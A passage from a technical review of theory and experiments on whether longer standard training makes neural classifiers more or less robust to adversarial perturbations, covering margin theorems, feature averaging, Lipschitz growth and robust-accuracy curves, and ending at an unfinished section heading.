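Progress is also slow, since the length of the weight vector grows only as $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. For gradient descent, $t$ is the sum of the learning rates used so far, so after a hundredfold cut in the rate, each epoch adds a hundredth as much to $t$ as before. After 10,000 epochs on MNIST, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and about 0.0012 with a schedule that raised the rate as the loss fell. The version of the theorem for finite steps also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

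### The smallest margin can grow while the others shrink

The normalized margin depends on the training example with the smallest score gap. The other examples can move closer to the boundary while that example moves away.

A linear classifier through the origin shows this clearly. It is homogeneous with $L=1$, and its slope is exactly 1 once its weights have length 1, so its normalized margin is the smallest input margin in the training set. Put 99 training examples at $(2,0)$ and one at $(0,\,0.3)$, all with label $+1$. (An example with label $-1$ has the same effect as its mirror image with label $+1$.) Gradient flow from zero then has an exact solution:

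$$w_1(t)=\tfrac12\ln(1+396\,t),\qquad w_2(t)=\tfrac{1}{0.3}\ln(1+0.09\,t).$$

The loss drops below 1 just before $t=2$. From there on, the margins and the robust accuracy on these examples are:

| Time $t$ | Margin of the 99 | Margin of the one | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 | Robust accuracy, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 100% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 100% | 0% |
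| ∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |

Early in training, the large group moves the weights towards the first feature. Once the network fits that group well, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the lone example, which turns the weights towards the second feature. Clean accuracy is 100% throughout. The smallest margin rises sixfold, as the theorem requires, while the average margin falls from 1.95 to 0.30. Long training would therefore improve robust accuracy in a test at a budget of 0.2 and reduce it at a budget of 1.

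### Convergence to non-robust networks

In a nonlinear network, even the smallest input margin can end up far below what is achievable. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on $m$ nearly orthogonal inputs in $d$ dimensions, each with norm $\sqrt d$.

A robust network for such data exists, with one neuron per training example and a bias that switches each neuron off for every other example. An attacker must then move an input by a distance of order $\sqrt d$ to change the label the network assigns it. This order is the best possible, because the inputs are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart.

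Gradient flow does not find this network. By the margin theorem and its extensions, the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem of maximising the normalized margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, though in a nonlinear network it need not be the best solution or even a local optimum. For two-layer networks, the conditions force the weights of each neuron into the form

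$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,a_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is not. Every neuron is thus a weighted sum of training inputs.

The attacker can exploit all the terms of these sums at once by subtracting a small multiple $z$ of $\sum_iy_ix_i$ from inputs of the positive class, or adding it to inputs of the negative class. Each of the $m$ nearly orthogonal components pushes the score toward the wrong class, so the effect grows in proportion to $m$, while the length of the sum grows only as $\sqrt m$. Vardi and colleagues prove that a perturbation of length $O\big(\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}\big)$ changes the predicted class of every training example, where $c$ is a lower bound on the share of the smaller class. If $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the inputs are close enough to orthogonal, that length stays bounded as $d$ grows, while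 the robust network's margin grows as $\sqrt d$.

The result holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training drives the loss to zero. Its limit on dataset size is much more restrictive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the theorem covers at most 1,024 examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they are nowhere near orthogonal. An extension covers any number of examples if only a few of them have exactly the smallest margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation flipped almost all labels even when the dataset was much larger than $d$.

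This theorem describes the limit of training, so it doesn't establish whether the network was more robust at some earlier point.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study gradient descent over finitely many steps in a similar setting. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Roughly half of the clusters have label $+1$ and the rest $-1$, and training uses only these labels.

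A linear simplification shows why combining the clusters is dangerous. Suppose the classifier adds up the centres of each class and uses the score

$$s(x)=\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\Big)^{\!\top}x ,$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the two sets of clusters. At any centre the score is $+d$ or $-d$, since the other centres are orthogonal to it. The gradient is a sum of $k$ orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt d$, so its length is $\sqrt{kd}$. The input margin is therefore $d/\sqrt{kd}=\sqrt{d/k}$. Two orthogonal centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, and a boundary halfway between them would leave each a margin of $\sqrt{d/2}$. With $d=3072$ and $k=10$, the summed classifier has a margin of about 17.5, while the halfway boundary gives about 39. The noise shifts an individual input's distance to either kind of boundary by only about 1. Both classifiers are almost perfectly accurate on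 clean inputs, but an attacker with a budget of 25 defeats the first on nearly every input and the second on almost none.

The actual theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, a small learning rate $\eta$ and small initial weights. It covers every step count from order $1/\eta$ up to $\exp(\tilde O(\sqrt k))$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Throughout that range, with high probability:

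- clean accuracy is at least $1-\exp(-\Omega(\log^2d))$;
- the weights of every neuron are within $o(d^{-1/2})$ of a common multiple of $\sum_j\mu_j/\|\mu_j\|^2$, summed over the clusters of the neuron's own class;
- robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is at most $\exp(-\Omega(\log^2d))$.

A network that is robust at a radius of order $\sqrt d$ exists for the same data.

The weights become an even sum of the cluster centres because training fits the clusters about equally well. Each step increases a neuron's component along a centre in proportion to the loss gradients of that cluster's examples. If the network fits one cluster better than the others, that cluster's loss is lower and its updates are smaller until the others are fitted as well.

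The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. They require $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, so the example with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions is well outside the theorem. Li and colleagues nevertheless simulated that case with 1,000 training examples and found averaged weights after 100 steps. The averaging also occurred with 50,000 examples, but it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights.

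A companion theorem shows that finer labels can make the network robust even after equally long training, so the length of training is not the cause of the fragility. If each example carries the label of its cluster and a multi-class version of the network learns to predict that label, the neurons align with individual cluster centres. The resulting two-class classifier is robust at a radius of order $\sqrt d$, for step counts from order $k^8/\eta$ up to the same upper limit. On CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five, a network trained on all ten labels likewise kept a higher robust accuracy under PGD than one trained on the two group labels.

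### Why a larger normalized margin can mean a smaller input margin

Comparing how much weight each solution needs shows why the margin theorem and these negative results are consistent. For example, suppose two networks both give a score gap of exactly 1 to each of ten orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt{3072}$, five in each class.

The averaging network needs one neuron per class. A neuron with output weight $v$ and input weights $w$ adds $v^2+\|w\|^2$ to the squared weight length, which is smallest when the two parts are equal and then comes to $2|v|\|w\|$. For this network the total is $\sqrt{8\cdot10/3072}\approx0.16$. The robust network needs ten neurons, each with a bias large enough to switch it off for the other nine inputs, and its total is about 20. The normalized margin here is 1 divided by this total:

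| Network | Normalized margin | Guaranteed input margin | Actual input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class | 6.2 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| One neuron per input | 0.05 | 0.1 | 28 |

The averaging network has 124 times the normalized margin of the robust network but is easier to fool. Its guarantee is close to its true margin, while the robust network's guarantee is almost useless because the upper bound on its slope is far above the slope an attacker would encounter. Training that increases the normalized margin can therefore strengthen the guarantee while moving the network away from the more robust solution.

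### Fragile features that dominate from the start

Each cluster centre in the averaging model would be a robust feature if a neuron used it alone. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead assume that some features in the data are fragile in themselves, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for real images. In their model, a few patches of each input contain a robust feature $u$ of the class at high strength $\alpha$, like a cat's ear in a photograph. Many other patches contain a non-robust feature $v$ at low strength $\beta$, like a faint texture. The attacker can change the input enough to replace $v$ with another class's non-robust feature, but not enough to erase $u$.

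The network is a two-layer convolutional one, which applies the same neurons to every patch. Let $A$ and $B$ be a neuron's components along $u$ and $v$. The activation function is cubic near zero, so early in training the components grow as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3,\qquad\frac{dB}{dt}\propto B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3 ,$$

with each sum running over the patches that contain the feature. The key assumption is that the second sum is much larger, so the fragile patches make up in number what they lack in strength.

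The solution of $dB/dt=SB^2$ is $B_0/(1-SB_0t)$, which grows slowly for a long time and then very quickly. A modest difference between the sums therefore decides which component becomes large first. In the simulation by Li and Li, each input has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 fragile patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If both components start equal, $A$ has only about doubled when the formula for $B$ diverges. In the real network, $B$ then enters the linear part of the activation and the network classifies the training data correctly. As a result, the loss and the gradient that would have increased $A$ both become small.

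After a number of training steps polynomial in $d$, clean test error is close to zero, but so is robust accuracy. The attack that lowers robust accuracy this far does not depend on the trained weights.

Li and Li do not say whether stopping standard training early would help, but their growth equations imply that it would not. The network learns almost nothing until $B$ starts growing rapidly, and from then on its accuracy depends on the fragile feature, so no checkpoint is accurate because of the robust feature.

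This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed mix of features. With two robust patches and 14 fragile ones, the sums would be 16 and 14, and from equal starting values the network would learn the robust feature first. There is little evidence on which mix is realistic. Li and Li built "robust" and "non-robust" versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and found that standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust versions. But they made those versions from the internal representations of a standard-trained network, so another standard-trained network may do well on them for that reason alone.

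Adversarial training starts the same way in this model, with the fragile feature growing first. It grows until the attack on the training inputs cancels it completely. After that it contributes no gradient, while the robust feature, which the attack cannot cancel, keeps growing. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150, although clean accuracy was already perfect, so stopping before then would have left the classifier with no robustness.

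### A bound that doubles with every epoch

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, offer a formula in which the number of epochs appears directly. Their main subject is graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, but they also give a version for ordinary networks. If an attacker changes the input by at most $\epsilon$ after $t$ epochs, the output changes by at most

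$$\gamma=\epsilon\prod_i\Big(2^t\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big),$$

where $W_0^{(i)}$ is the starting weight matrix of layer $i$ and $W_*^{(i)}$ is the local optimum that training approaches. Ennadir and colleagues take the growth of this bound as proof that more epochs make a network more vulnerable.

The proof does not support that reading. It assumes that the gradient is at most $K$ times the distance from the optimum, for some constant $K$, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/K$. The triangle inequality then gives, for each step,

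$$\|W_t\|\le(1+\eta K)\,\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta K\,\|W_*\| .$$

Repeating this $t$ times produces the factor $(1+\eta K)^t$, which is $2^t$ at the largest permitted learning rate. Each repetition treats the update as if it pushed the weights straight outward, even though the updates are supposed to lead to $W_*$. For example, if a network has a single weight that starts at its optimum of 1, the gradient is zero, so the weight never moves and the network's true sensitivity to the input remains 1. After 20 epochs, the formula allows a sensitivity of about 3.1 million.

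A smaller learning rate slows the growth of the bound, but the growth is still exponential in $t$. Ennadir and colleagues note that for small $\eta$ the factor is roughly $1+t\eta K$, which is linear in $t$. That approximation fails once $t\eta K$ is no longer small. With $\eta K=0.01$, the factor after 1,000 epochs is about 21,000, while the linear formula gives 11.

The bound also limits the change in the output. Long cross-entropy training can increase this change by enlarging the scores, even if no label becomes easier to change. In the homogeneous networks of Lyu and Li, the product of the layers' weight lengths grows no faster than $\ln t$, far slower than $2^t$ for every layer. The formula also does not strictly apply to such a run, because the loss has no finite optimum for the weights to approach.

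A second version of the bound reverses the trend. Suppose the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction. Gradient descent with learning rate $1/K$ then brings the weights closer to the optimum by at least a factor of $1-\mu/K$ per step, and the bound becomes

$$\gamma=\epsilon\prod_i\Big((1-\mu/K)^t\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big).$$

This falls as $t$ increases. The first version grew with $t$ because we did not know where the updates lead, which we do know under strong convexity. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the second version does not show that longer training is safe either. Ennadir and colleagues did find in experiments on graph networks that accuracy under attack rose and then fell, but only the experiments support that finding.

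### Where theory predicts an early robust window

An early robust window is a stretch of training in which the network is already accurate and more robust than it will be later. The clearest theoretical support for such a window comes from regression. Scetbon and Dohmatob derive one for linear models under large enough Euclidean attacks, and Hou, Peng and Yang for an approximation to very wide networks that would eventually fit noisy labels. The classification theorems above offer much less support.

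By contrast, Lyu and Li's margin theorem implies that the guaranteed distance from the boundary grows for the training example with the smallest margin. The theorem allows a window at larger budgets, as in the example with 100 training points, but does not predict one in general. Vardi and colleagues' theorem describes only the end of the training path. The weights may approach that end very slowly, so a real run could stop long before the theorem applies.

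In the feature-averaging analysis of Li and colleagues, the network is never both accurate and robust within the range of training steps they study, at least for attacks of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The same holds for the structured-data model of Li and Li at its chosen perturbation budget. The bound of Ennadir and colleagues can't be used to find a useful stopping point, because it is smallest at $t=0$, when the network has learned nothing. They acknowledge that it is difficult to find the balance between clean accuracy and robustness by theory.

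Of these results, only the margin theorem gives a reason to expect robustness to improve late in standard training, and that improvement would be gradual. Except in the adversarial training that Li and Li analyse, none of the theorems predicts that robust accuracy will stay near zero long after clean accuracy has levelled off and then rise sharply.

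## Experiments in which margins shrink during standard training

In several experiments on standard training, networks were more robust at some early point than at the end, though theory gives little reason to expect this in deep classifiers. The timing of this loss differs between experiments, and it determines whether stopping early would help. Stopping early would help if margins keep shrinking after clean accuracy has levelled off, because an earlier checkpoint would be nearly as accurate and more robust. It would not help if the margins shrink while the network is still learning to classify, because the robustness would be lost before any checkpoint became accurate.

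### DeepFool distances after every epoch

The most direct measurements come from Mickisch and colleagues, who trained convolutional and fully connected networks with cross-entropy loss. Their most detailed results are for a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. At every epoch they ran DeepFool on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images and averaged the perturbation lengths, once in the $\ell_2$ norm and once in $\ell_\infty$. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded, so the averages include every sampled image.

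Before training, all the images were very close to the decision boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch, then fell and never returned to that peak. It fell fastest in the early epochs, while test error was also dropping, and kept falling more slowly after the error had almost stopped changing. The pattern was the same in both norms and persisted when training continued past 40 epochs. Training images were no further from the boundary than test images.

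A dense network on MNIST gives the clearest case for stopping early. Its training and test errors both reached almost zero within a few epochs, but the average distance kept falling afterwards by a small but visible amount.

The error bars on these curves are small, but they reflect only the choice of images, not how much the curves would vary if the same network were retrained from different starting weights.

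### Two explanations that do not fit

Mickisch and colleagues have not proven why the distances decline, but they argue against two obvious explanations. The first is overfitting, in which a network fits its boundary so closely to individual training images that it classifies new ones less accurately. Overfitting should raise test error, but the distances fell in epochs when test error was also falling. The distances were also equal for training and test images, which is further evidence against overfitting.

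The second candidate is lack of capacity, with the network too small to be both accurate and robust. To test this, Mickisch and colleagues trained the same architectures again on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, replacing half of each batch with PGD-altered images. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance again jumped in the first epoch, but then stayed fairly high, with only a slight decline that began later. On MNIST, it rose slightly over the run. The adversarially trained MNIST network also reached near-perfect clean accuracy, with an average $\ell_2$ distance almost twice that of the standard one. A dense network is therefore large enough to combine accuracy with wider margins on MNIST, but standard training doesn't produce those weights. MNIST is easy, though, and capacity could still matter on harder datasets.

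### Misclassified images pull the boundary closer

Mickisch and colleagues also separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones. The misclassified images were much closer to the boundary on average, and this distance shrank as training went on. The same happened in adversarial training, even though the average distance across all images stayed roughly stable.

They suggest that the loss function is responsible. Cross-entropy penalises mistakes heavily, so each update pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the epoch before, which fits the idea of a boundary gradually approaching the same images. When the boundary passes one of them, the image becomes correctly classified with a margin close to zero, which lowers the average margin of the correctly classified images. This can't be the whole explanation,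 because the distances of correctly classified images from the boundary also shifted towards zero in general.

The misclassified images make the average distance harder to interpret. For a correctly classified image, a shrinking margin means less robustness. For a misclassified image, it means that the network is closer to getting the answer right. Consider 1,000 images at two invented checkpoints:

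| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 700 at distance 1.0 | 700 at distance 0.8 |
| Newly correct | none | 200 at distance 0.3 |
| Wrong | 300 at distance 0.4 | 100 at distance 0.2 |
| Average distance | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.9 | 70% | 0% |

The average distance falls by 22%, but robust accuracy at the smaller budget rises by 20 percentage points. The curves of Mickisch and colleagues therefore don't show that robust accuracy was highest in the first epoch. The distance was largest then, but the network was less accurate than it later became.

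### How far to trust the distances

Because DeepFool gives only upper estimates, Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their results with other strong attacks or with formal verification, which would give lower bounds. They also call for tests on more varied architectures and harder tasks. They report the same trend on CIFAR-10, but in the appendix they defer those results and a discussion of the architectures to a future version of the paper. The detailed evidence therefore covers only two datasets of small greyscale images.

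One likely source of error would make the true decline steeper than the measured one. The paper's definitions treat the network's outputs as softmax values, which are probabilities computed from the logits. Suppose that DeepFool ran on these probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, the difference between the two probabilities is $\tanh(g/2)$, and dividing it by the length of its gradient gives

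$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sech}^2(g/2)\,\|\nabla_x g\|}=\frac{\sinh g}{\|\nabla_x g\|}$$

for the first step, where the logits would give $g/\|\nabla_x g\|$. The step is 1.8 times as long at $g=2$ and 34 times as long at $g=6$. As the network became more confident, DeepFool would tend to overshoot the boundary by more, which would lengthen the measured distances. The distances fell anyway.

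### Two CIFAR-10 curves that level off

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that most of the margin is lost early in training. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. They propose that training has a fast "clinging" phase, in which the decision boundary moves very close to this surface, and a slower "dimpling" phase, in which the boundary bends slightly to put each training image on the correct side. The training loss depends only on the network's scores at the training images, so the scores can change steeply in directions that lead off the surface. These steep changes make shallow bends sufficient, but they also leave every image close to the boundary.

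To test this, Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and plotted the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated for many epochs without falling further. They do not say which attack or algorithm they used to measure the distance, so the curve is hard to compare with the DeepFool curves. They also do not describe the first-epoch jump that Mickisch and colleagues found.

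Their evidence for where the boundary lies is stronger than their evidence for when it got there. On a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that could move only along the estimated surface needed perturbations about six times as long as those of an unrestricted attack. An attack that could move only off the surface needed perturbations just 1% longer than the unrestricted attack's. This supports the claim that the nearest boundary lies in a direction in which natural images do not vary. But because the network was already trained, the experiment cannot show when the boundary got there.

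Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tested whether networks learn robust features first and fragile ones only later, to gain the last points of accuracy. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it on the full test set every four epochs, and more often at the start. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. This avoids counting an untrained network's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

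The success rate of $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks rose slightly while clean accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then fluctuated around a constant level. The success rate of attacks that rotate and shift the image stayed roughly flat throughout, at 89% to 95% for the most thorough search. Wang and Horne concluded that the network used fragile features from early on and did not rely on them more heavily later in training. This contradicts the idea that the last few points of accuracy reduce robustness the most.

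A flat success rate still allows robust accuracy to improve, because

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

If the attack's success rate stays at 50% while clean accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, robust accuracy rises from 40% to 47%. Stopping such a network's training early would lower both accuracies.

Robustness may still be falling during the flat part, however. Wang and Horne's PGD attack took only seven steps, and growing logits may have weakened it as training went on. If margins kept shrinking at the same time, the two effects could cancel out. Mickisch and colleagues found that distances keep falling late in training, but they used different datasets, so the two results need not conflict.

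### Growth in input sensitivity

The proposed explanation for shrinking margins is that the logits become steeper faster than the gaps between them grow. The most direct test would record the logit gap and its gradient on the same images at every epoch, but most measurements so far cover only the steepness.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* follows the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the scores anywhere in the input space. In that 2023 study, fully connected ReLU networks learned to classify MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. Nobody can compute the constant exactly for such networks, so the study tracks a lower and an upper bound on it. From the start of training to convergence, the bounds grew by these factors:

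| Hidden-layer width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

The lower bound matters more here because its growth means that the networks became much steeper somewhere. But score gaps also grow from almost nothing during training, and if they grew 63-fold, a 63-fold increase in slope would leave margins unchanged. The comparison with the untrained network also does not separate the period when accuracy rises from the period after it levels off.

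*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports a similar rise in the average pairwise Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10. This constant limits how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the input changes. It grew during warm-up, before the method's penalty on steep slopes took effect.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients of the loss with respect to the input. To a first approximation, an attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the attack's norm. In the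 paper's experiments, the average size of this gradient closely tracked adversarial vulnerability.

The paper's introduction refers to the minimum of the training loss, but the test loss makes more sense. As a network grows more confident, each remaining mistake adds more to its test loss, so the test loss can rise while test accuracy is still improving. If the paper means the test loss, stopping at its minimum would give up a little accuracy and avoid much of the damage.

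This finding is hard to reconcile with Wang and Horne's flat curve. Part of the difficulty is that the loss gradient measures two things at once. With two classes, a logit gap of $g$ and a probability of $p$ for the correct class, its length is

$$\|\nabla_x L\|=(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x g\| .$$

Take again the image whose logit gap grows from 2 to 6 while the gradient of the gap grows from 1 to 10:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
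|---|---|---|
| Estimated margin, $g/\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert$ | 2 | 0.6 |
| $1-p$ | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.12 | 0.025 |

The loss gradient shrinks almost fivefold even though the image has become easier to attack. On a badly misclassified image, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the loss gradient is nearly as large as the gradient of the scores. The average loss gradient therefore depends heavily on how many images the network gets wrong. This may explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference in gradient length between training and test images, while Mickisch and colleagues found no difference in distance to the decision boundary.

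The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), which contains nearly the same passage, adds that only a few studies have begun to explore it. Both describe a mathematical framework from 2025 that treats training as a random process and predicts how an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant changes over time. The bound is computed from the layers' weight matrices and can be far above the slope near any real image, so even a perfect prediction of the bound would not show how the margins change.

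### Robust accuracy that peaks and then falls

Average distances and slopes are indirect evidence for choosing a checkpoint. Two sets of experiments measured accuracy under attack during training, and in both it peaked before training ended.

Ennadir and colleagues, who also gave the bound that grows with every epoch, did this for graph neural networks. Their two main datasets, Cora (2,708 papers and 5,208 links) and CiteSeer (3,327 papers and 4,552 links), are networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to assign each paper to a field. They trained a small two-layer network for 300 epochs and repeated each experiment ten times.

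The attacker in this setting adds or removes links. Ennadir and colleagues used two gradient-based attacks, Mettack and a version of PGD for graphs, with budgets from 10% to 40% of the links (roughly 520 to 2,080 changes on Cora). Clean accuracy rose until it reached a plateau. Accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined, so the gap widened. Ennadir and colleagues recommend stopping at that peak, when clean accuracy was already close to its final level.

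Early stopping is most useful when training follows this pattern, but the experiment leaves some doubt about the cause. Ennadir and colleagues do not say which attack produced the curves or at which epoch the peak came. Mettack was designed to corrupt a graph before training. If the networks here also trained on the altered graph, the late decline could come from fitting false links, so it would not show that margins had shrunk. Changes to links also have no direct equivalent in image classification, where the attacker adjusts every pixel by a small amount.

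The other experiments concern fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large dataset continues training on a smaller one for a specific task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. They took one already trained on 14 million ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on five image datasets in seven ways, from updating every weight to updating only the final layer.

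A fine-tuned model can become accurate within a few epochs, so one measurement per epoch could miss the peak. Li and colleagues therefore ran PGD every 50 training steps up to step 700, and less often after that. Each attack used 15 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $1/255$, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell steadily to about 10%. Across all the fine-tuning methods, robustness rose with accuracy at first and then declined, and the trade-off appeared within the first three epochs.

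An attack that became less effective during training would raise measured robust accuracy, so it cannot explain this decline. The early figure of 25% could be too high if PGD missed some adversarial examples at that stage, so the drop might be smaller under a stronger attack. Stopping at the peak would have more than doubled robust accuracy, but the model would still have failed on three quarters of the test images under a very small attack.

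Which weights were updated also mattered. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuning methods by the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each reached at any checkpoint. BitFit, which changes only the bias terms, did especially well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers, did best on Caltech-256 and on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. LoRA and Adapter, which adjust weights in or near the attention layers, also lost robustness somewhat more gradually than full fine-tuning.

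Li and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the model picks up fragile features of the new dataset. They support this with a linear model that has $d$ equally weighted, weakly informative features, in which fine-tuning doubles the weights of $k$ of them. They conclude that updating more weights lets the model reach 99% accuracy with weaker, more fragile features. Their derivation wrongly treats the added weights as acting on new, independent features, when they act on the same ones. If fine-tuning changes every weight, it doubles them all, which changes none of the linear classifier's predictions. The measured decline does not depend on this model, but its cause remains unproven.

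Accuracy on images in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, showed no such peak and closely followed ordinary accuracy. A checkpoint chosen with that kind of test could therefore resist attacks poorly. Evidence on fine-tuned models is still limited, and *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) notes that there is not yet a comprehensive evaluation across attacks and datasets.

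### Variation between training runs

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), a large study, also reports that longer training has inconsistent effects on "robustness", but it calls a model robust if its performance hardly changes when training is repeated with a different random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The study measures robustness as the difference between the best and worst results over 100 runs, without attacking the inputs. A network that scored 91% in every run would be perfectly robust in this sense, even if tiny perturbations could make it misclassify every image.

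For a 20-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Epochs | ResNet mean accuracy | ResNet range (points) | Transformer mean accuracy | Transformer range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.94% | 11.04 | 56.23% | 3.29 |
| 50 | 88.20% | 2.18 | 75.32% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 90.18% | 1.54 | 77.45% | 1.49 |
| 125 | 90.58% | 1.81 | 77.76% | 1.72 |
| 200 | 91.19% | 1.18 | 78.16% | 1.31 |

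Most of the improvement came in the first 50 epochs, and the range then moved up and down. Time-series forecasting models varied more. Autoformer's average error grew from 0.459 after one epoch to 0.511 after ten, and its range of errors tripled. The range for NLinear, a simple linear model, shrank from 0.019 to 0.0008 over the same number of epochs. In all four forecasting models, the range was at or near its smallest in the epoch with the lowest average error.

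These results affect how far a single training curve can be trusted, though they cannot settle whether long training makes a network easier to attack. Ten epochs into training, two ResNets that differed only in their seed could be 11 points apart in clean accuracy. Coakley and Gundersen did not measure how much robust accuracy varies between seeds. If it varies as much in the early epochs, a peak in one run could be due to chance, and an experimenter would need several runs to tell whether robustness consistently peaks around the same epoch.

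## Experiments in which robustness rises late in standard training

In four other studies of standard training, networks became more robust to adversarial attacks long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Stopping training early would leave such networks less robust. Robustness rose late under both weak and strong attacks, but the largest reported gains were measured with an attack that long training can make ineffective.

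### Gains on MNIST after the network fits every training image

Lyu and Li, whose margin theorem gives a reason to expect late gains, compared one network at five moments of a single run. It was a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, without biases except in the first layer. To get far into training quickly, they set each epoch's learning rate to a tuned constant divided by the previous epoch's average loss, so the rate grew as the loss fell. They saved the network when the loss first fell below each of four thresholds, and again after 10,000 epochs:

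| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

Training accuracy was 100% at all five checkpoints. Lyu and Li ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label. On test images, the five checkpoints had almost the same robust accuracy at budgets below 0.2, where 0.2 is equivalent to changing a single pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At larger budgets, robust accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next up to epoch 935. The final network was clearly more robust than the one at epoch 38, but at some budgets it was little or no better than the one at epoch 935. The last 9,000 epochs more than doubled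 the normalized margin, but they added little robustness and lowered clean accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The ranking stayed the same when Lyu and Li changed the attack's settings.

Training would take far longer to reach the same point with an ordinary fixed learning rate. After 10,000 epochs at a fixed rate, the normalized margin was only slightly larger than the faster schedule's at epoch 107. The comparison starts at epoch 38, so it can't show whether the network was even more robust in its first few epochs.

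### DeepFool distances in the terminal phase

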